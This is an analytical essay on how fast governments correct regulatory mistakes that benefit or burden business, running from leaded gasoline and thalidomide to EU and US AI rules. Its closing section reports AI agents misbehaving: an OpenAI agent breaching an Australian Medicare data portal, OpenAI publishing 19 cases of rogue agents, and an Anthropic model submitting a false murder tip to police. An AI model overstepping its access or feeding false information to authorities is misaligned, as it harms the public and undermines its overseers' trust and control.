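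An obscure harm can also last for decades when hardly anyone profits from it. For years doctors advised parents to lay babies on their fronts to sleep. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues concluded in 2005 that a proper review of the studies available by 1970 would have shown that this increased the risk of sudden infant death. Britain did not launch its main campaign to put babies on their backs until 1991. The lag of about 21 years is close to those for lead and most CFCs, though no industry was defending the old advice. This is only one case, but it makes it much harder to assume that lead or CFCs would have been withdrawn quickly if nobody had profited from them.

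The conditions therefore replace the claim as an explanation where harm is sudden and easy to trace. They don't replace it entirely, because firms influence the conditions. Grünenthal played down the nerve damage, and Boeing left the control system out of the manual. Comparing only errors with equally visible harm misses the cases in which harm stayed hidden because of profit. The conditions also leave most of the cigarette case unexplained, since Congress passed its weak warning law after the government's advisers had traced the harm, and a blunter warning would not have required a substitute product.

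Business profits may hinder the correction of rules that allow dangerous products onto the market more than they hinder the withdrawal of the products themselves. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide within two weeks of Lenz's warning, but West Germany did not pass a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs were safe and effective until 1976, and it took effect in 1978. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash. In December 2020, Congress tightened the system under which Boeing's own employees help certify its aircraft, but kept it in place. One respectable reason for keeping it is that the FAA would need many more engineers to do the work itself. Lindblom's distinction between ordinary issues and corporate prerogatives would also predict this outcome. The United States moved faster on drugs, passing a law in October 1962 that required proof of effectiveness and stronger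 evidence of safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pressing for a drug bill before the disaster, and the pictures of injured children helped him get it passed.

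## Studies of many cases: false alarms, lobbying and rulemaking

Hand-picked cases such as thalidomide and the yacht tax cannot show how often governments make each kind of mistake, or how long a typical mistake lasts. Several researchers have studied much larger sets of cases. Some counted false alarms, and others measured how often lobbyists get what they want or how long an agency takes to write a rule. None of these studies compares how long governments take to correct mistakes that profit businesses with how long they take to correct mistakes that burden them, but the studies test parts of the hypothesis.

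### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should sometimes act against a suspected danger before they have proof. Critics argue that it leads to many false positives, most of which would be burdening errors. For a 2001 European Environment Agency book on ignored warnings, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

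In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature, interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. The full list appears in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter in the agency's second volume.

To count as a false positive, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label. Later evidence must also have given at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner relied on international scientific reviews where these existed, then on national reviews, and otherwise on journal articles. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

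| Verdict | Cases | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics overlooked other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox 2007), a reply in the same journal, objected that many of the "real" risks were highly uncertain. According to Cox, Hansen and his colleagues had treated statistical associations as proven causes and regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. By such criteria, even a nonexistent risk could count as real. The list gives this objection some support, because it includes monosodium glutamate among the real risks although the FDA classes it as generally safe.

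The sorting criteria also leave out a common kind of excessive regulation, very expensive rules against tiny but real dangers. These could never be false positives, because the criteria counted any hazard that people were exposed to as a real risk. Hansen and Tickner accept that judging whether a rule is excessive is highly subjective.

The share of false positives depends heavily on the 32 unsettled cases. Of the 64 cases that were real risks, false positives or unsettled, 4 (about 6 per cent) were false positives. If every unsettled case proved harmless, the share would be 36 in 64, or 56 per cent. The 88 cases came from people collecting examples of overreaction, not from a sample of rules, so neither figure is an error rate for regulation. For the same reason, the list can't establish Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives.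 The false negatives they had in mind came from a book whose editors had selected cases because they were false negatives.

### How long the four false positives lasted

In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and on 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. In a British study that summer, researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. The government went ahead and vaccinated about 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the vaccinations in December after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, among vaccinated people.

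The corn case was even shorter. A fungus called Southern corn leaf blight had ruined much of the 1970 crop, so in 1971 the Department of Agriculture arranged for farmers to plant more corn. The blight came back but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

The other two mistakes lasted much longer. In 1968 the FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. A World Health Organization review concluded in 1981 that food treated with moderate doses was safe. The FDA allowed irradiated spices in 1983 and red meat in 1997. In March 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress suspended the ban that November and required a warning label instead. In 1980 a large National Cancer Institute study found no overall increase in bladder cancer among users,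 but Congress kept the label until December 2000.

| False positive | Time in force | Lag from first good evidence of safety | Who mostly bore the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swine flu vaccination | 9 months | About 5 months | Government; people the vaccine injured |
| Extra corn planting | One season | Under a year | Probably government and farmers |
| Limits on food irradiation | 15 years (spices) to 29 years (red meat) | 2 to 16 years | Food companies, slightly |
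| Saccharin label | 23 years | About 20 years | Makers of diet products, slightly |

Hansen and Tickner suggest that over-regulation "can be quickly caught". In their four cases, the two mistakes that mainly burdened the government were caught quickly, but the two that burdened firms were not. This appears to contradict the hypothesis of asymmetric correction, since the saccharin label and lead in American gasoline lasted about equally long after the evidence turned against them.

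However, neither of the lasting rules cost firms much. Shoppers were reluctant to buy irradiated food, so companies lost little by being barred from selling it. The label on saccharin replaced a ban that would have hurt much more, and Congress stopped that ban within eight months, though dieters and diabetics wanted saccharin too, so the soft-drink companies were not solely responsible. The pattern suggests that firms get quick relief from rules that are expensive enough to fight, while cheaper ones may last for decades, but four cases are too few to establish this. People who write books about overreaction are also unlikely to notice a rule that lasted only a few months, so the quickest corrections are probably missing from the list.

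### Influence over the text of rules

A larger body of research examines whether business gets the policies it wants. American agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before they adopt a final version. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from business influenced the final rules, and business had more influence on rules where it supplied a larger share of the comments.

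Agencies can resist lobbying, though. The Niskanen Center describes research by Rachel Augustine Potter, who found that agencies facing pressure propose complicated rules and set short comment periods, which leaves lobbyists less time to respond. It also describes Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies are especially responsive to comments from coalitions of very different organisations.

Important rules then go to the White House's Office of Management and Budget, where groups can ask for a meeting. The Center for Progressive Reform reports in *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* that 65 per cent of participants represented industry and 12 per cent represented public interest groups. The centre campaigns for stronger regulation, but the meetings are on the public record.

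Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, tested whether these meetings affect the final rules. They collected 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups had lobbied on 126 of them. For 119 of those, they could use software to compare the text the agency sent for review with the text it later published. On average, about 18 per cent of the text differed. They controlled for each rule's importance and length, among other things, and accounted for groups choosing which rules to lobby on.

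| Who attended the meeting | Extra change in text per meeting (percentage points) | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only industry | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Only public interest groups | 5.0 | 3.3 |

Haeder and Yackee conclude that public interest groups do not seem to have the same kind of influence as industry, because the estimate for industry is statistically significant and the estimate for public interest groups is not. That conclusion is too strong, since the estimate for public interest groups is twice as large but very imprecise. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of roughly 3.4 if they are treated as independent, so chance could easily account for the gap. The data are consistent with industry having either more or less influence per meeting than public interest groups. Industry's advantage may lie mostly in the number of meetings it attends.

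The software also measured only how much a rule's text changed, not whether the rule became stricter or weaker. Two examples in the article show how varied the changes are. In one, the FDA was ending the last permitted medical uses of ozone-depleting chemicals, and drug companies asked for more time for a common asthma medicine and got another year in the final rule. This slightly lengthened the correction lag for CFCs, though patients who relied on the medicine may have needed the delay. In the other, a union of administrative judges lobbied against new rules on hearings, and the Social Security Administration dropped a minimum number of cases that each judge had to handle per year.

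Influence over a rule's content is different from influence over its timing. A firm might win a weaker rule and get it sooner, or lose every argument about the text and still delay the rule by five years. Lobbying before any draft exists is closer to what the hypothesis describes. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee, 2012) describes private conversations in which lobbyists try to keep a matter off an agency's agenda. If they succeeded, the correction loop would stop before anyone had to decide, and there would be no text for software to compare.

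### How rarely policy changes

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues sampled the issues lobbyists were working on instead of picking famous cases. They drew organisations from the federal lobbying register, with the most active ones most likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent issue he or she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the payment of social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years.

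Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, and on about six in ten after four years. So policy changed in the second two years on roughly one in seven of the issues where it had not changed in the first two. If that rate continued, the remaining issues would wait about 13 more years on average for a change.

When policy did change during the four years, large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. This fits poorly with Lindblom's 1959 account of muddling through, in which policy moves by frequent small steps. It fits better with his 1979 complaint that veto powers make even small steps too rare.

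Money had little to do with who won. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52 per cent of the issues where the comparison was possible, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 per cent. Neither figure differs significantly from 50 per cent. One reason is that rich and poor groups often work on the same side. Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2010) found in a companion paper, *Advocates and Interest Representation in Policy Debates*, that only 27 per cent of the pairs of opposing sides had mainly business groups on one side and mainly citizen groups on the other.

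The dispute over sulphur in gasoline, one of the 98 issues, resembles the later history of lead. Environmentalists and carmakers wanted less sulphur, and refiners resisted. The EPA cut the permitted amount by 90 per cent. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, the cost of new equipment bankrupted many small refineries in the West. These refiners got no quick relief. The evidence supported the rule, and another large industry wanted it.

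Baumgartner and colleagues point out that these results don't show that money is unimportant. Existing policy already reflects the lobbying of earlier decades. If a company won a generous permission in 1980 and only has to keep it in 1999, a study that begins in 1999 will record a stalemate, and the company will seem to have achieved nothing. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that groups that have succeeded before have a reason to keep spending to protect what they won.

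The advantage of the status quo, like veto powers, produces an asymmetry only if the chance of change depends on who seeks it. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence on this, using the same 98 issues. After four years, unopposed business groups had succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for unopposed citizen groups.

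An unopposed group is usually asking for a change, since nobody needs to defend a policy that nobody attacks. If that holds here and the chance of success is constant over time, the figures imply that businesses wait about two years on average and citizens about ten. This gap can arise without any company defeating an opponent.

But the two groups asked for different kinds of things. Good Authority gives the example of businesses that wanted money for helicopters the army already used and needed, while citizen groups wanted changes to the criminal justice system. Reforming criminal justice is harder because it means persuading many officials to change how they work, whereas a helicopter purchase fits into next year's budget. The gap therefore reflects both the influence of business and the difficulty of the requests, and nobody has checked which requests would have corrected a mistake.

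In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the 98 issues to see whether the winners are still the winners. Four years is too short to observe most of the lags in the histories of lead and tobacco, so a twenty-year follow-up is much more relevant to the hypothesis.

### Rich citizens, united business and public attention

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied whose opinions policy follows, using 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies from 1981 to 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle- and high-income people and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. According to a news report that Vote Earth Now reposted as *Study: US is an oligarchy, not a democracy*, the government adopted about 18 per cent of the proposals that only one in five affluent people supported, and about 45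 per cent of those that four in five supported. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference.

The main difficulty is that the two income groups usually agreed. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the data in 2017 and found that majorities of the middle-income and rich groups wanted the same thing on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle-income group 47 per cent. Rich people may also want different policies from firms, as when a surgeon with a high income favours strict limits on solvents. The original study is more useful as further evidence of inertia, because more than half of the proposals with strong support among the affluent still failed.

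Political scientists have also found that business does worse on some issues than Lindblom's thesis suggests. In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to study issues on which American business was united, and found that business often lost. Baumgartner and colleagues explain that an issue that unites every kind of company, such as workplace safety or the cost of health care, also tends to mobilise unions, consumers and a political party. Business is more likely to succeed when a single industry wants something that few others notice.

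Pepper Culpepper reached a similar conclusion from different evidence in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another whose managers object. Managers generally got the rules they wanted when voters paid no attention, because politicians left the details to those who understood them. Expertise and access counted for less once the public became interested.

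These findings narrow the hypothesis. A profitable error should last longest when it is technical and concerns one industry, as was the case with leaded gasoline between 1926 and 1965. Public attention should speed up correction, as it did after the factory deaths of 1924.

### How long it takes to write a safety rule

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, measures delay more directly. It covers all 58 significant standards that OSHA, the workplace safety agency, completed between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, to complete, and ranged from 15 months to 19 years. Most workplace hazards are profitable errors, because removing them usually costs the employer money.

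Even these figures understate the lag. GAO measured from the agency's first announcement that it was working on a standard, which may come years after the first evidence of harm. It also left unfinished standards out of the average. One of these was OSHA's limit for silica, a dust that scars the lungs, which the agency began working on in 1997 and did not complete until 2016.

Congress or a court set deadlines for nine of the 58 standards, and these took 55 months on average. By subtraction, the other 49 averaged about 100 months. This suggests that much of the delay is avoidable, but Congress may have set deadlines for the hazards that were easiest to deal with or most urgent. It also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures in at least three cases.

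By law, OSHA must go through the same steps to revoke a standard as to issue one, so the usual procedure can delay the removal of a useless rule as well as the closing of a dangerous gap. In that respect, it is unfair to compare these eight years with the 126 days in which Congress canceled the ergonomics rule. Congress bypassed the procedure by using the Congressional Review Act, which provides a fast vote to cancel a new rule but no fast vote to create one. This asymmetry applies only to recent rules and only when both houses and the president agree.

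Nobody knows how much of OSHA's delay is due to employers. Experts and officials told GAO that the causes included additional procedures, changing priorities and courts that demand extensive evidence. In EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, the official who directed the audit says that in some cases her team could not tell what had caused the delay. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* argues that the comment process invariably delays rules and favours the firms they would regulate. It acknowledges that several scholars, including both Yackees, question how much delay the process causes.

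Visible victims don't always bring quick repairs, as one OSHA case shows. In 2006 the US Chemical Safety Board recommended a rule to prevent explosions of combustible dust. According to testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, a sugar dust explosion killed 14 workers in Georgia in 2008, and iron dust killed five in Tennessee in 2011. The deaths were sudden, the cause was clear and the newspapers reported it, but OSHA never issued the rule and took it off its agenda in 2017. The rule would have applied to many thousands of workplaces, from bakeries to sawmills, whereas thalidomide and the 737 MAX were single products that somebody could withdraw.

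### A direct test

To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to sample decisions before knowing which were mistakes. They might list every major health, safety and environmental decision that a few agencies made between 1980 and 2000, and draw from the list at random. The list should include decisions not to regulate, which are harder to find. Petitions would help, because people often ask American agencies for a rule, and a written refusal records when the agency decided not to regulate.

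A panel of scientists would then judge from current evidence whether each decision was mistaken, without being told who had profited. They should require the same degree of confidence for a false positive as for a false negative and group unsettled cases separately. These steps would answer much of Cox's objection. Other researchers would record which firms gained or lost money from each mistake, and how much. This would separate rules that burden a whole industry from those that, as in Stigler's capture theory, protect some firms at the expense of others. Finally, someone who knew neither set of results would record when the first credible evidence appeared and when the effective repair was made.

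Many mistakes would still be in force when the study ended. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who outlive a trial, and they solve it with survival analysis, which compares the rate of events over time and keeps the unfinished cases in the calculation. If profitable errors were repaired at half the yearly rate of burdening ones, the number of completed repairs needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would be about

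4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 2)² ≈ 65,

assuming equal numbers of each kind. If one decision in five was a mistake, and governments had since repaired two-thirds of the mistakes, the researchers would need to examine about 490 decisions. To detect a rate that was only a third lower, they would need about 1,430.

*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) describes a project at the research institute Resources for the Future that planned to examine whole classes of environmental rules to avoid biased selection. Data problems made this infeasible, and the project ended with nine case studies, most of them chosen through competitions. Across 34 comparisons, officials had tended to overestimate slightly both the costs and the benefits of their rules. This evidence is weak, but it does not suggest that officials' initial errors mostly favour business or mostly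 burden it.

The sample should also contain costly rules that turned out to be right, to check whether governments repeal them as quickly as mistaken ones. The researchers should compare the lags twice, once across all mistakes and once among mistakes whose harm was equally easy to see, to separate the effect of profit from the effect of visibility.

They would also need to record the time from each decision to the first credible evidence, which the correction lag excludes. For leaded gasoline, this was the 39 years between the federal committee's report and Patterson's article, nearly twice the strict correction lag that followed.

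## How AI policy mistakes have been handled since 2023

That kind of study is not yet possible for AI policy. Most of the rules date from 2023 or later, and governments withdrew or postponed several before they took effect, so there is little evidence about which were mistakes. But researchers can record who pays for each rule, how quickly governments changed it and what they knew at the time. One European law allows an unusually close comparison because it both relieved firms of a burden and closed a profitable gap.

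### Relief and a ban in one law

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its most demanding duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or keeps a lift safe. Their suppliers must, among other things, manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The first of these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier. It postponed the duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as lifts by a year, to 2 August 2028.

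The Omnibus also banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into realistic sexual images without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

| | Postponed duties | Nudification ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gains | Companies that sell or use high-risk AI | People in the images, mostly women and girls |
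| Start of strong public pressure | June and July 2025 | January 2026 |
| In effect | 27 July 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Time since that pressure began | 13 months | 11 months |
| Time since the first good evidence | 15 months | More than 6 years |

Governments were among the first to ask for a delay to the EU's AI Act. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that Poland suggested a pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June 2025 and that the Czech Republic wanted at least two years. Kroet's *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025) reports that on 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and the French AI developer Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". The Commission turned down a general delay that month, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European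 Commission not opening door* records, but proposed one on 19 November in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025).

### Was the original deadline a mistake?

The companies had a good argument, because the standards meant to spell out their duties were late. The AI Act states those duties in general terms, and technical standards are supposed to turn them into steps engineers can follow. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. A Council of the EU timeline shows that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the duties were due to take effect. In October 2025 the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), took what they called an exceptional measure and let drafts skip the final vote if consultation went well. Even so, they adopted the standard on quality management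 only on 12 July 2026, three weeks before the duties were due, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Many national authorities were late too. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council gave both delays as reasons for the new dates and warned that keeping the old dates would significantly raise costs. A small company that guessed at the requirements in 2026 might have had to redo the work in 2027.

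Critics saw the delay as a favour to large technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with lobbying papers. Two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, had asked for at least 12 months between the publication of standards and the start of the duties. They got roughly what they wanted, since the quality-management standard took effect on 14 October 2026, about 13 and a half months before the new deadline. But anyone who accepted the argument about standards would have chosen a similar date, so the date doesn't show whether the lobbyists pressured officials or persuaded them.

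The companies did not get everything they asked for. They had also wanted a pause on the duties for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, but those duties began on time in August 2025. The Commission had proposed that companies should no longer have to register systems that fall into a listed high-risk category but that the companies themselves judge not to be high-risk. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish mandatory registration altogether. Parliament and the member states kept it in a simplified form.

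But the delay went further than the missing standards required in two ways. First, the Commission had proposed that the duties start earlier if the standards and other guidance were ready earlier, and by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The final law made those the only dates. This gave everyone more certainty, but companies will keep the whole delay even if the standards arrive early. Second, the law largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A recruitment program that goes on sale in 2027 may therefore be exempt for years, and its makers and users will have invested in a version that never had to meet the duties. Coate and Morris's theory of policy persistence predicts that such investments make the exemption harder to withdraw.

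The original timetable was probably a burdening error, since it depended on standards that did not exist. The first clear sign was the missed deadline of April 2025, so the correction lag was about 15 months. Nobody had yet operated under the duties themselves, so it was unclear whether they were also a mistake. The Omnibus corrected the timetable on fairly good evidence, but it also eased some duties, such as staff training, largely because companies had complained about the burden.

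### Seven years of nudification apps

The ban looks fast only if it is timed from the scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Around the new year of 2026, Grok users produced large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. *Nudification blocks* (Năstase, 2026) reports that by 23 January Brussels was considering a ban under the AI Act. Britain brought forward a criminal offence, and regulators in several other countries expressed concern or opened investigations, according to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*.

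An app called DeepNude had already become notorious in June 2019 for making fake nude images of women. In October 2020 the security company Sensity reported that users of a Telegram bot had shared such images of more than 100,000 women. The EU's ban on these apps comes just over six years after that report. In that time, EU legislators negotiated the entire original AI Act without prohibiting them.

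The ban then passed quickly, in part because companies wanted relief. Only the Commission can propose EU laws, so members of parliament who want a new prohibition need a bill to attach it to. Michael McNamara, who co-led Parliament's work on the bill, told Euronews (2026) that people saw the Omnibus as a chance to fill a gap in the law. Greens/EFA, which campaigned for the ban, called the bill an "attempt at weakening AI rules" that it had turned into a win (*Nudifier ban*, 2026). Without a bill that companies were eager to see passed before August, the ban might have taken much longer.

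Few important companies had reason to oppose it. The specialised sites are mostly small and often offshore. The law forbids general image generators only if they foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards, which most large developers already claimed to have. Some victims also had unusual political influence. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. The link was often indirect, and manipulated images of only eight were still online.

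Unlike the postponement, the ban has to be enforced to have an effect. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most visited sites still worked in Germany and Italy on the day the ban began. Those sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. He and a colleague uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026). The lack of authorities had been a reason to postpone the duties on companies, but legislators let the ban begin anyway, which gave victims more protection in law than in practice.

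A first-day test can't show how enforcement will turn out. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, and that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification tools from spreading. Those companies may be easier to influence than an anonymous site, since Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on services from Google and Cloudflare. The EU has set no fixed deadline for removing the images, while American and British rules now require platforms to remove them within 48 hours.

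### American laws: withdrawn, softened and delayed

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump had promised during his campaign to rescind the order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than 15 months after it was signed. Nobody had shown that the reporting requirement was a mistake, and it cost little for companies with billions in funding. The quick reversal was probably due more to party politics than to an urgent need to relieve companies of the requirement.

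The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to adopt safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and, from 2026, hire independent auditors every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while their rival Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it judged models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it might create a false sense of security. His criticism is reasonable, because a small model used in a hospital can be more dangerous than a large one used in a word game.

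A year after the veto, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which Anthropic supported. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law does not require audits. New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition and caps the first fine at $1 million. It does require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

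Illinois revived the audit requirement in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years later than they would have under California's SB 1047. If going without audits is a mistake, the veto of SB 1047 extended it by about two years. In that time, three states tried different combinations of rules, and Illinois adopted the audits that California had rejected. This is close to the "muddling through" that Lindblom defended in 1959.

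In May 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, due to take effect in February 2026. The governor signed it with reservations and soon called for changes. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law to June 2026, and in May 2026, before it had taken effect, replaced it with a narrower one due to start in January 2027.

Other companies and politicians have tried to block state AI laws altogether through federal preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws as part of a budget bill. Unlike the cigarette labelling law of 1965, the ban set no national rule to replace the state laws. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from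 states that kept burdensome ones. By November 2026 New York was nevertheless registering developers under the RAISE Act.

The industry has also begun to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Companies are on both sides, as carmakers and lead producers were in the 1970s, but the side that wants fewer rules has so far had more money.

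### Who comments and who lobbies

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 458 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023, though much of that probably went to other issues, including privacy and competition law. These totals show growing interest but don't measure what the money achieved.

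*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies tell regulators in public. It draws on 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses submitted 709 of the comments (27 per cent), more than any other group. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, contrary to critics' common fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses.

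Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators through an information advantage. They add that the lack of citations is hard to reconcile with companies' calls for "evidence-based" policy, which may be a way to delay regulation. The result is useful but narrow, because counting citations can't measure influence and a company's most valuable information often has no citation. If a developer tells an agency that a test would take six months, officials may have no other source. The sample also leaves out proposals that lobbyists kept off the agenda.

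In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These are impressions from a small group, but they fit Yackee's research on lobbying before any draft rule exists.

### Chatbots that befriend children

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Users who form an attachment talk longer and are more likely to pay, so a company can profit from features that are risky for lonely children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, the best-known provider, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had exchanged romantic and sexual messages with one of its characters. More families sued over the following year.

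California passed the first broad safeguards for companion chatbots in October 2025. Since January 2026, SB 243 has required companies to have procedures for users who mention suicide and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. The vetoed bill, which technology companies had lobbied against, would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. Newsom feared that the bill would amount to a complete ban on these chatbots for minors, and he thought minors needed to learn to use AI safely.

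Character.AI went further than the new law required and stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia's lawsuit. By then it faced several more lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry. Stopping these chats drove away some of its most devoted users. In October 2026 the company announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform. Lawsuits may have been only one of its problems, but they can hurt a start-up with one product much more easily than they could hurt the tobacco companies.

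Researchers have studied companion chatbots less than social media. But if it was a mistake to let companies court children as users of these chatbots, California began to correct it within 15 months of the first lawsuit over a child's death. Social media companies had operated for more than 15 years before any country adopted a strict age limit. The chatbot cases are more like thalidomide in that the families could identify the product and had the messages to show a judge.

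### Incidents that surface months later

Visible victims can speed up a correction only if someone tells the public about them. In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June. In July an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, and the company told the police about it two months later.

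Part of each delay may be the time a company needs to notice what its agent did. The company gains nothing from this time and can lose a great deal. But once it knows, staying silent postpones bad publicity and perhaps new rules. Outsiders can't tell the two kinds of delay apart, which is one reason to require companies to record when they first learn of an incident.

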